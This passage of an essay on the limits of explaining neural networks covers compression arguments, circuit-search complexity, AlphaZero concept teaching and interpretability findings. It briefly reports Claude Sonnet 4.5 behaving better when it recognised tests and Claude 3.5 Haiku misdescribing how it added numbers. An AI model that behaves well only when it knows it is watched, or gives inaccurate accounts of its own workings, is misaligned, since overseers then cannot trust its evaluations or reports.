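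Suppose we store our million coin tosses on a memory chip that takes a number from one to a million and returns the result of that toss. Any explanation that let us work out all the chip's answers would have to be about a million bits long, as long as the table of results. The chip therefore fails the working test and is a true counterexample to the universal claim. Unlike Chaitin's Omega, it is finite and cheap to build.

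But the chip is an uninteresting counterexample. We know how it works and where its contents came from, and we can explain any one answer by pointing to the table entry. We also don't expect there to be a reason behind a particular series of coin tosses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a series of observations as incomprehensible if it is purely random and so can't be compressed.

Neural networks can store random tables too. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 50,000 photographs one of ten labels at random, then trained ordinary image networks, which learned essentially all the labels. The list of labels takes about 166,000 bits, and no description of which photograph got which label can be much shorter. But the networks people rely on generalise to new data, so they can't consist entirely of random tables.

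Most real systems mix pattern and chance. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the shortest description of a million tosses is about 469,000 bits long. The 90% rate is the only part worth understanding, and the rest is noise. So a system can have a very high Kolmogorov complexity even though there is little about it we don't understand. Low complexity doesn't guarantee that we can understand a system either, as Rule 30 showed.

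### Short explanations that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long string that looks random. In the 1980s Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub devised one that we can run by hand. We multiply two primes to get a number M. Starting with the seed, we repeatedly square the number we have and keep the remainder after dividing by M. Each time, we write down 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

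With M = 11 × 19 = 209 and a seed of 3, the remainders are

9, 81, 82, 36, 42, 92, 104, 157, 196, 169, 137, 168

and then 9 again. The output is 110000010110, repeated forever. If the primes have 300 digits each, the output normally won't repeat in any practical amount of time.

Anyone who knows the seed and the two primes, p and q, can find any bit without working through the earlier ones. After n steps the remainder is the seed raised to the power 2ⁿ, modulo M. We can replace the exponent 2ⁿ with its remainder after dividing by the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. In our example these are 10 and 18, so we divide by 90. At step 1,000, dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 90 leaves 16. The number is therefore 3¹⁶ modulo 209, or 36, and the bit is 0.

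This explanation does well on every part of the working test, because it is exact and short, takes much less work than running the generator, and shows what another seed would produce. But to someone who sees only the output, the bits look like coin tosses. Umesh and Vijay Vazirani proved that an efficient way of predicting them would give an efficient way of factoring M. Nobody knows how to factor a 600-digit M efficiently on an ordinary computer.

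The generator has an explanation, so it is a counterexample only to the claim that humans can always find one. Even that depends on P and NP being different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If P = NP, we could quickly solve any problem whose answers we can quickly check. Checking a proposed seed is quick, so we could also find the seed quickly.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to hide a generator like this inside a network. Training works by small improvements, and a nearly correct seed typically gives an output no closer to the right one than a random guess. But a person could put one there deliberately, and then Christiano's hope of improving an explanation step by step alongside the model would probably fail.

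### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers looking for circuits in ordinary networks can't try every possible sub-network the way Méloux and colleagues did with their tiny networks. A network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible sub-networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a more efficient search method could always succeed in a reasonable time.

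One study of multilayer perceptrons treated a circuit as a set of neurons and found that many searches for circuits are NP-complete. We can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, but a fast method for finding answers would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers we can check quickly. If P and NP are different, no such method exists.

| What we ask for | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
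|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that give the network's answer on their own | NP-complete | Harder still |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| At most k neurons that switch the answer when we give them their activity from another input | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| At most k neurons that include part of every circuit that works | At least as hard | At least as hard |
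| A circuit that works, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast method known | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast method known | Unknown |

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is especially hard because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input where it fails. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and several kinds of method that are right only most of the time.

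It is much easier to find a circuit that works but may contain many neurons it doesn't need. We can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that last neuron. Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a popular automated method in 2023 that also removes one component at a time, leaving it out if the removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues think the method has a mixed record because it is good at finding such circuits, which can look convincing on the test data and then fail elsewhere.

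However, a problem is NP-complete because of its hardest cases, and the networks people train may not be among them. SAT solvers also work on an NP-complete problem, yet Salo and Törmä used one to find their self-perpetuating patch in the Game of Life. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate some of the circuit searches into problems for these solvers. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

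That evidence is mostly that existing methods find circuits that are unfaithful or disagree with one another. This could mean the problem is hard for typical networks, or just that the methods are crude. Measuring how the work of finding circuits grows with size in networks people train would be more informative.

An explanation also doesn't usually need the smallest possible circuit, because a circuit of 60 neurons may be no harder to understand than one of 50. None of these results is evidence that no explanation exists. A sufficient circuit always exists, since the whole network is one, so the hard part is finding a small one.

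### Proofs that a computer can check but nobody can read

Sometimes a search finds an explanation that no person can follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. They listed about 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that any such map could be reduced to a smaller one that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

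Mathematicians can follow this strategy, but the checking took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody had gone through all of this argument, and mathematicians believed the result partly because they trusted a computer, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting it as a proof changed what "proof" means. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how we check a proof, not part of what makes something a proof.

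Teller's reply seems right about proof but doesn't help with explanation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. This removed most of the remaining doubt but made it no easier for a person to see why the result holds in every case. Other mathematicians have reduced the list to 633 arrangements, but nobody knows whether a readable proof exists.

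A more extreme example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that we can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that we can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes, and reading it at one character per second would take around six million years.

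Even so, the proof has a fairly low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program that produced it is much shorter and could produce it again. The proof has too many steps for a person to follow. It also gives little idea why the limit is 7,825 and not, say, 9,000. There may be no better reason than that the cases happen to come out that way, but it would be very hard to prove that no shorter explanation exists.

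### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of text

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, argues against explaining advanced AI models in detail, based on how short an explanation must be for a person to grasp it. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could easily keep in mind would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such a reduction were possible, the essay argues, we could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

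The essay supports this by citing the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. It adds that much of a model's size is needed to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short summary would leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

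A theorem gives the argument some support. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation that was right about every input would amount to a program for computing the model's answers, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program.

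But the definition alone doesn't determine how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, which might be half of them or one in a trillion. It also applies to the shortest program, not the file of weights, which may be much longer than necessary. Engineers regularly shrink trained networks with little loss of performance, though by far less than a factor of a billion.

A one-paragraph limit is also too strict. The working test allows people time, training and paper, and physics students learn explanations much longer than that. It is harder to say what people could do with an explanation a gigabyte long, which would fill about 2,000 books.

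One answer is to explain one behaviour at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the goal of interpretability as explaining what a network does on a chosen subset of its inputs. An account of how a language model adds two-digit numbers doesn't have to cover how the model answers questions about French history. This answers the size argument against the universal claim, because that claim requires only a separate explanation of each behaviour. It helps less with questions such as whether a model will ever deceive its users, because the answer might depend on every part of the network.

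We can also choose a higher level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any machine that processes information. For the small network that Gross and colleagues studied, they would be:

- **Computational.** It finds the largest of four numbers.
- **Algorithmic.** It pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.
- **Implementation.** It multiplies certain tables of weights.

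The first two descriptions take a line each, however many weights the network has. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building up an explanation from single neurons and circuits, not to short descriptions like these. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules, and recommend looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. But a higher-level description still has the problem of unusual cases, because it is kept short by leaving things out.

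Finally, many people could share the work of understanding a system. Probably no single engineer understands every part of a large airliner, but one team understands the engines and another the wings, and they write down what each part must do for the others. Mathematicians similarly shared the work of classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the symmetries of finite objects. The proof fills tens of thousands of pages by about 100 authors.

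If each person could master two books, 1,000 people could together master an explanation of one gigabyte. For a terabyte, each would need to master 2,000 books. Dividing the explanation also works for aircraft because designers separated the parts and specified how they fit together, which nobody did for a neural network. Cheng quotes Anthropic's interpretability team as saying that we seem to understand aviation "at the level of the Wright brothers" while routinely flying 747s. Still, a group whose members can answer each other's questions can predict how an aircraft will behave and repair it, which for most practical purposes counts as understanding it, even if no one person understands all of it.

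### Expert systems and self-reference

Cheng's own argument doesn't depend on the length of an explanation. Cheng reasons that if rules people can read could completely describe a language model's behaviour, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human experts. Expert systems are much less capable than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones nobody can put into rules.

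The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the expert systems people built to every possible set of rules. Programmers in the 1980s wrote down what experts could tell them, and their failure shows that those rules were inadequate. There might be better rules that no expert could state but that researchers could extract from a network. Even if some of a network's abilities can't be put into rules, those aren't necessarily its valuable ones, since something can be both valuable and easy to explain, as a calculator is.

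Cheng replies that the obstacle is one of principle, because language and logic are discrete while the variables in a skill are continuous and all affect one another. In the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox perfectly, the best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has already gone. But scientists have written equations for many systems of this kind. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger-wagging, for example, is a continuous equation that fits on one line. A network also stores its weights with a finite number of digits, so its arithmetic is a complete set of discrete rules. A person can't grasp these rules because they are too long, so the obstacle is again size.

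Cheng misstates Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem when considering whether AI could do the explaining. Cheng says that a model can't fully explain itself because the theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some statements about arithmetic neither provable nor refutable. A system can contain a full description of itself. For example, many short programs print their own code.

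Cheng also argues that using a larger model to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because the larger model then needs explaining. But we can check an explanation without understanding the model that found it, just as we can check a seed or a proof without knowing how a computer found it. A person studying a neural network also faces no self-reference, because the network is not their brain. The preprint therefore doesn't establish a limit on explanation, although Cheng is right that people can often do things they can't put into words.

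### Alien concepts and the chess experiment

A short explanation can still be beyond us if it relies on ideas we can't form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those humans understand. Some of the machine's concepts may be new to humans but learnable with effort or a good explanation. They call a concept alien if it can't be effectively translated into human terms. Their explanatory optimism amounts to the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how an AI behaves.

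Nobody has identified a concept that humans certainly cannot understand. In one sense we can translate any concept in a neural network, because we can write down the arithmetic that computes it. So an untranslatable concept would have to be one whose translation is too long or too strange to help. It is also hard to tell whether a concept is impossible to learn or just hasn't been taught well yet.

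Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns of activity in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without a human match and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

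Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers searched for directions, each involving as few neurons as possible, along which activity was higher throughout the continuation AlphaZero preferred than throughout those it rejected. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the disagreement might reflect something the program had learned only recently.

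They then filtered out concepts that were not teachable. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required each concept to be new to humans, which they judged by whether they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

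Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

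| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance left Black's king slightly exposed, so a later queen sacrifice worked when it would otherwise have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

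Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But people solve whole numbers of puzzles, so with eight rises and two falls the standard error can't be less than about 0.32. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is much less decisive than the published standard error suggests.

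The experiment also had no comparison group that studied other strong moves by AlphaZero. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it.

It isn't clear how much the grandmasters understood, either. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move, but admitted that it may not be obvious what the concept's examples have in common. The players may have acquired a skill that neither they nor the researchers can put into words. That would be enough to win more games, but under the working test, an explanation must also let people reason about what would happen if the position were different.

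Schut and colleagues chose concepts that seemed easy to teach, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn. Their method would also miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction in the network's activity. The two concepts on which scores fell might be too alien for humans to grasp, but with about four puzzles before and after the lesson, chance is a more likely reason for the drop.

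## What has been found inside evolved and trained systems

Nobody knows what a full explanation of AlphaZero would look like, so it is hard to say how much of it people could understand. Smaller systems are easier to judge because researchers can take them apart and check each piece. Their findings are the most direct evidence about the restricted claim.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a real chip, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other.

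An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, but this circuit had none, and many people told Thompson it couldn't work without one. Each of the circuit's cells responds in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

The evolutionary program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played the tones for five seconds and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It kept the best string, made 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing the better ones, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly.

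Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, and found that it was using only 32. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. They must have influenced neighbouring cells by another route, perhaps through the power supply. When he moved the whole design to a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

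In a further analysis published in 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell found that the circuit responds to the length of each input pulse, which is 500 millionths of a second for the lower tone and 50 millionths for the higher one. While the input is high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state. The output is correct within 200 billionths of a second after the input falls. So something must record the length of the pulse while every part of the circuit they could measure is inactive.

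They could explain most of what happens next. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other parts turn this into a steady output. The process relies on exact delays in certain wires. The unconnected cells lie next to these wires, and changing the delays in a simulation caused faults similar to those seen when the cells were held fixed.

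The researchers never found out what records the length of the pulse. They ruled out stray signals circulating in the circuit and heat from its own activity, and suspected that a small electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate components worked.

By the five-part test, the account of the oscillations is a good explanation, because it is short, a person can follow it, and it correctly predicts what happens if the delays change. The account of the timing is incomplete, but the timing is unlikely to lack an explanation, because a leaking charge would be ordinary physics. It would not appear on a diagram of logic gates, so anyone who looked only there would miss it.

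The partial explanation was still useful. No short test would reveal whether an evolved circuit might work for months and then suddenly fail. Thompson and Layzell could argue that such a failure was very unlikely because every pulse returns the logic gates to the same fixed state.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers who fail to explain a system usually can't tell whether the system is inexplicable or their methods are inadequate. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and early Atari games consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

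Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, changes a few stored numbers, and moves on to the next. This explanation easily passes the five-part test, so a good method should lead towards it.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked which of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games because they do simple jobs, such as adding two bits, that one game needs and another doesn't. A researcher who saw only the removal results might wrongly conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

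An analysis of the chip's wiring was little more informative. It sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one, and revealed nothing about the instruction cycle. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure without explaining how the chip processes information.

Failure to find an explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a method misses 95% of the explanations that exist, and we initially think a system has a 50% chance of having one. If the method finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 49%.

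We shouldn't conclude that brains and neural networks have explanations like the chip's, because people designed the chip in separate parts so that they could understand it. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been doing the same calculation over and over. This is difficult to arrange in a brain, but interpretability researchers can easily give a neural network a thousand versions of the same sum.

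### Adding numbers on a circle

Small networks that do modular addition are among the best-understood networks that nobody designed by hand. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clock arithmetic works this way: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these, but much later in training it became accurate on the other pairs too. By then it was using trigonometry:

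1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles for a and b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.
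4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency isn't enough, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores 2.6.

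This explanation does very well on the five-part test. It is much shorter than a list of the network's weights, a person can do the calculation on paper, and it correctly predicts that removing one of the five frequencies will do more harm than removing other frequencies.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found networks that add in a different way. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the positions of a and b on the circle, instead of adding their angles. This point lies in the direction (α + β)/2, at a distance of |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. The direction is enough to work out the sum. But if the two positions are opposite each other, the halfway point is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. A Clock network doesn't have this weakness, so we can tell the two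 apart by checking for it.

Some networks use both methods at once. According to a summary of this research by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, a small change in a network's design can abruptly switch it from one method to the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use a single, more general method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 14 is in both sets.

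Because 113 is prime, a cycle of 113 numbers doesn't divide into smaller cycles. McCracken and colleagues show that the neurons respond to approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on the circle for one frequency. Each frequency therefore narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

They also prove that networks need few frequencies. For numbers modulo 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer will outscore every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and twelve are enough for numbers modulo one million. They trained networks of several designs with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grew this slowly in all but the simplest design, which uses every possible frequency.

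This is some of the best evidence for the restricted claim, because one short explanation covers many networks that had seemed to work differently. But the explanation leaves out how a network combines the two numbers, which is what distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Predicting which sums a particular network is likely to get wrong still requires the more detailed account. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that the explanation extends to other kinds of group. Researchers chose modular addition partly because it has a neat mathematical structure, so this success is weak evidence about messier tasks.

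### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC published it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand large models completely. It has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second-largest:

| Neurons | Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
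|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a hand-made version that is always right. After it reads x and then y, its two neurons hold y − x and x − y, with any negative value replaced by 0. It picks the first number if the first neuron's value is positive and the second number otherwise. Given 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so it picks the 3.

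The trained network does almost the same subtraction. For some inputs, it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,048, so it makes a mistake when they are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC scores an explanation by how well it lets us calculate a network's accuracy from the weights. One test is whether the calculation is more efficient than sampling. For the smallest network, ARC needed only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

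The other way is surprise accounting, which counts the bits of unexplained luck that remain. Each fact that ARC has to check in the weights adds to the total. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11. The explanation of the smallest network totals about 40 bits. ARC considers that network fully understood because training plausibly had to select the weights to about that precision.

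In the network with 432 weights, ARC has worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. They track the largest number so far and what the largest would have been without one of the last few numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate.

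But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its hand-made version. It also hasn't worked out how the small errors in its account add up, a problem similar to the structureless noise that Gross and colleagues encountered. Readers who took up the challenge have made some progress. One found a formula that closely predicts the activity of four neurons from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared.

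The explanation of the 432-weight network is short and easy to follow, but it fails the accuracy part of the test because we can't use it to derive the network's 95.3% accuracy. Running the network on 1,000 random lists typically gives that accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points and takes about three million multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop. ARC says that matching this by analysing the weights would be a major research breakthrough.

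ARC thinks researchers probably need to be able to understand networks of this size easily before they can fully understand a language model, which has billions of weights. This seems right for full understanding, but very small networks may be unusually hard to explain for their size, because they have no neurons to spare. ARC's hand-made version needed 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network, though it was also more accurate.

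### Arithmetic and other behaviour in language models

Language models can also add, although they learned to do it mostly from text. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several of them and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general method or a memorised table. Many neurons each follow a narrow rule, such as becoming active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and then favouring certain answers. No single rule gives the right answer, but together the rules account for most of the models' accuracy.

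In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave an explanation that looks very different. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and argued that the models add by a version of the Clock method.

These explanations may be compatible. Suppose a neuron responds to sums that end in 5. We can describe this as a narrow rule or as a response to one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. A set of such rules might be how a network carries out its trigonometry. The two explanations still suggest different answers to what-if questions. If the rules are separate, removing one should affect only the sums it covers, but damage to a shared circle should affect sums of every size.

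In March 2025 Anthropic published studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model in everyday use. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of more interpretable features, then traced which features influenced an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer and another determined the last digit, 5, which together gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

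Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The restricted claim is about most of the behaviour that matters, so a quarter is far too little to support it. But the figure measures one method at one time, and the microprocessor study suggests that such failures are weak evidence that no explanation exists. The successes also call for caution, because the researchers chose the prompts and decided for themselves what counted as satisfying.

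The explanations of single answers do reasonably well on the five-part test. They are short, people can follow them, and the researchers checked some of them by intervening on the model. For example, the model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The explanations are weakest on accuracy, because they rely on an approximation that leaves out some of what the model does.

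### Whether training favours structure that people can explain

Wolfram argues that we should expect results like these, or worse. In 2024 he studied a very simple learning system called a rule array, which works like a cellular automaton except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. To train it, he changed the rule at one randomly chosen place, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times.

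In one experiment, the pattern that grew from a single live cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps. Training found many solutions, most of which looked like a complicated mess that happened to end at the right time. A person can solve the problem much more simply by putting a second rule in one well-chosen place, but training usually missed this solution.

He also trained an array to compute a simple mathematical function. After 50,000 attempted changes it came close to computing the function, but again he couldn't see any mechanism in how it worked. He compares this kind of learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, rather than from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. He therefore expects no general narrative explanation of trained systems, though he allows that they will contain some regularities.

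The main objection is that training may favour parts that a network can reuse, and Wolfram's tasks gave little opportunity for reuse. The pattern that had to last 50 steps always started from the same single cell, so a solution that worked by luck did as well as a general method. When he trained an array on the function, the examples included every valid input, so the array never had to handle a new one.

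The network that adds modulo 113 was trained with a penalty for large weights, and memorising about 3,800 separate sums takes larger weights than using one method for all of them. This is probably why it eventually switched to the Clock method, which also works for sums it had never seen.

Recurrent networks read their input one piece at a time. Some learn to report whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and do so perfectly for strings far longer than any in their training. During training, internal states that require the same future answers merge, until the network behaves like a simple machine with a fixed set of states, which a person can draw on a sheet of paper.

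Wolfram has a partial answer to this objection. He also searched for the smallest rule arrays that compute the rule for a single cell of Rule 30, and these showed no obvious structure either. An array he designed for people to follow was considerably larger. So pressure to be small may favour a shared method without making that method easy to understand.

How a system learns also seems to affect how orderly its solution is. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful single change, rather than a random one, he got a slow but orderly solution to a problem of the same kind, with a target of 30 steps. Ordinary neural network training is more like this than like random changes, since it adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. But always making the most helpful change usually got stuck on the mathematical function, so it isn't a general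 way to get orderly solutions.

Even when training favours some kind of structure, it may not always produce the same one. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks. Networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same task.

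On this evidence, training tends to produce structure that people can explain when one general method uses fewer of the network's resources than many special cases. Language models probably contain both general methods and special cases, since they can often reuse a method for grammar and arithmetic but not for recalling the names of presidents' wives.

### How researchers changed their aims

In 2025 some interpretability researchers became less hopeful about understanding whole networks. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests from users than linear probes, which are much simpler detectors trained directly for the task. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

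In December the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would choose practical safety problems, measure progress on them, and use whatever method worked best, even if it involved little or no interpretability. The team changed direction partly because complete explanations had proved harder to find than it had hoped, and partly because newer models had started to do things worth studying directly.

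In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. They identified patterns of activity that represented this recognition, and when they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising the tests. The researchers could learn this without explaining the rest of the network.

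Other researchers kept the ambitious goal but changed the networks. In November 2025 OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, were much smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. These models take far more compute to train and run, so the method can't yet explain the models people use. But it shows that training can directly favour structure people can follow, so how explicable a network is depends partly on how we train it.

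ARC has also kept the ambitious goal but dropped the requirement that people can understand the result. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", and regards its analysis of the second-largest-number networks as a warm-up.

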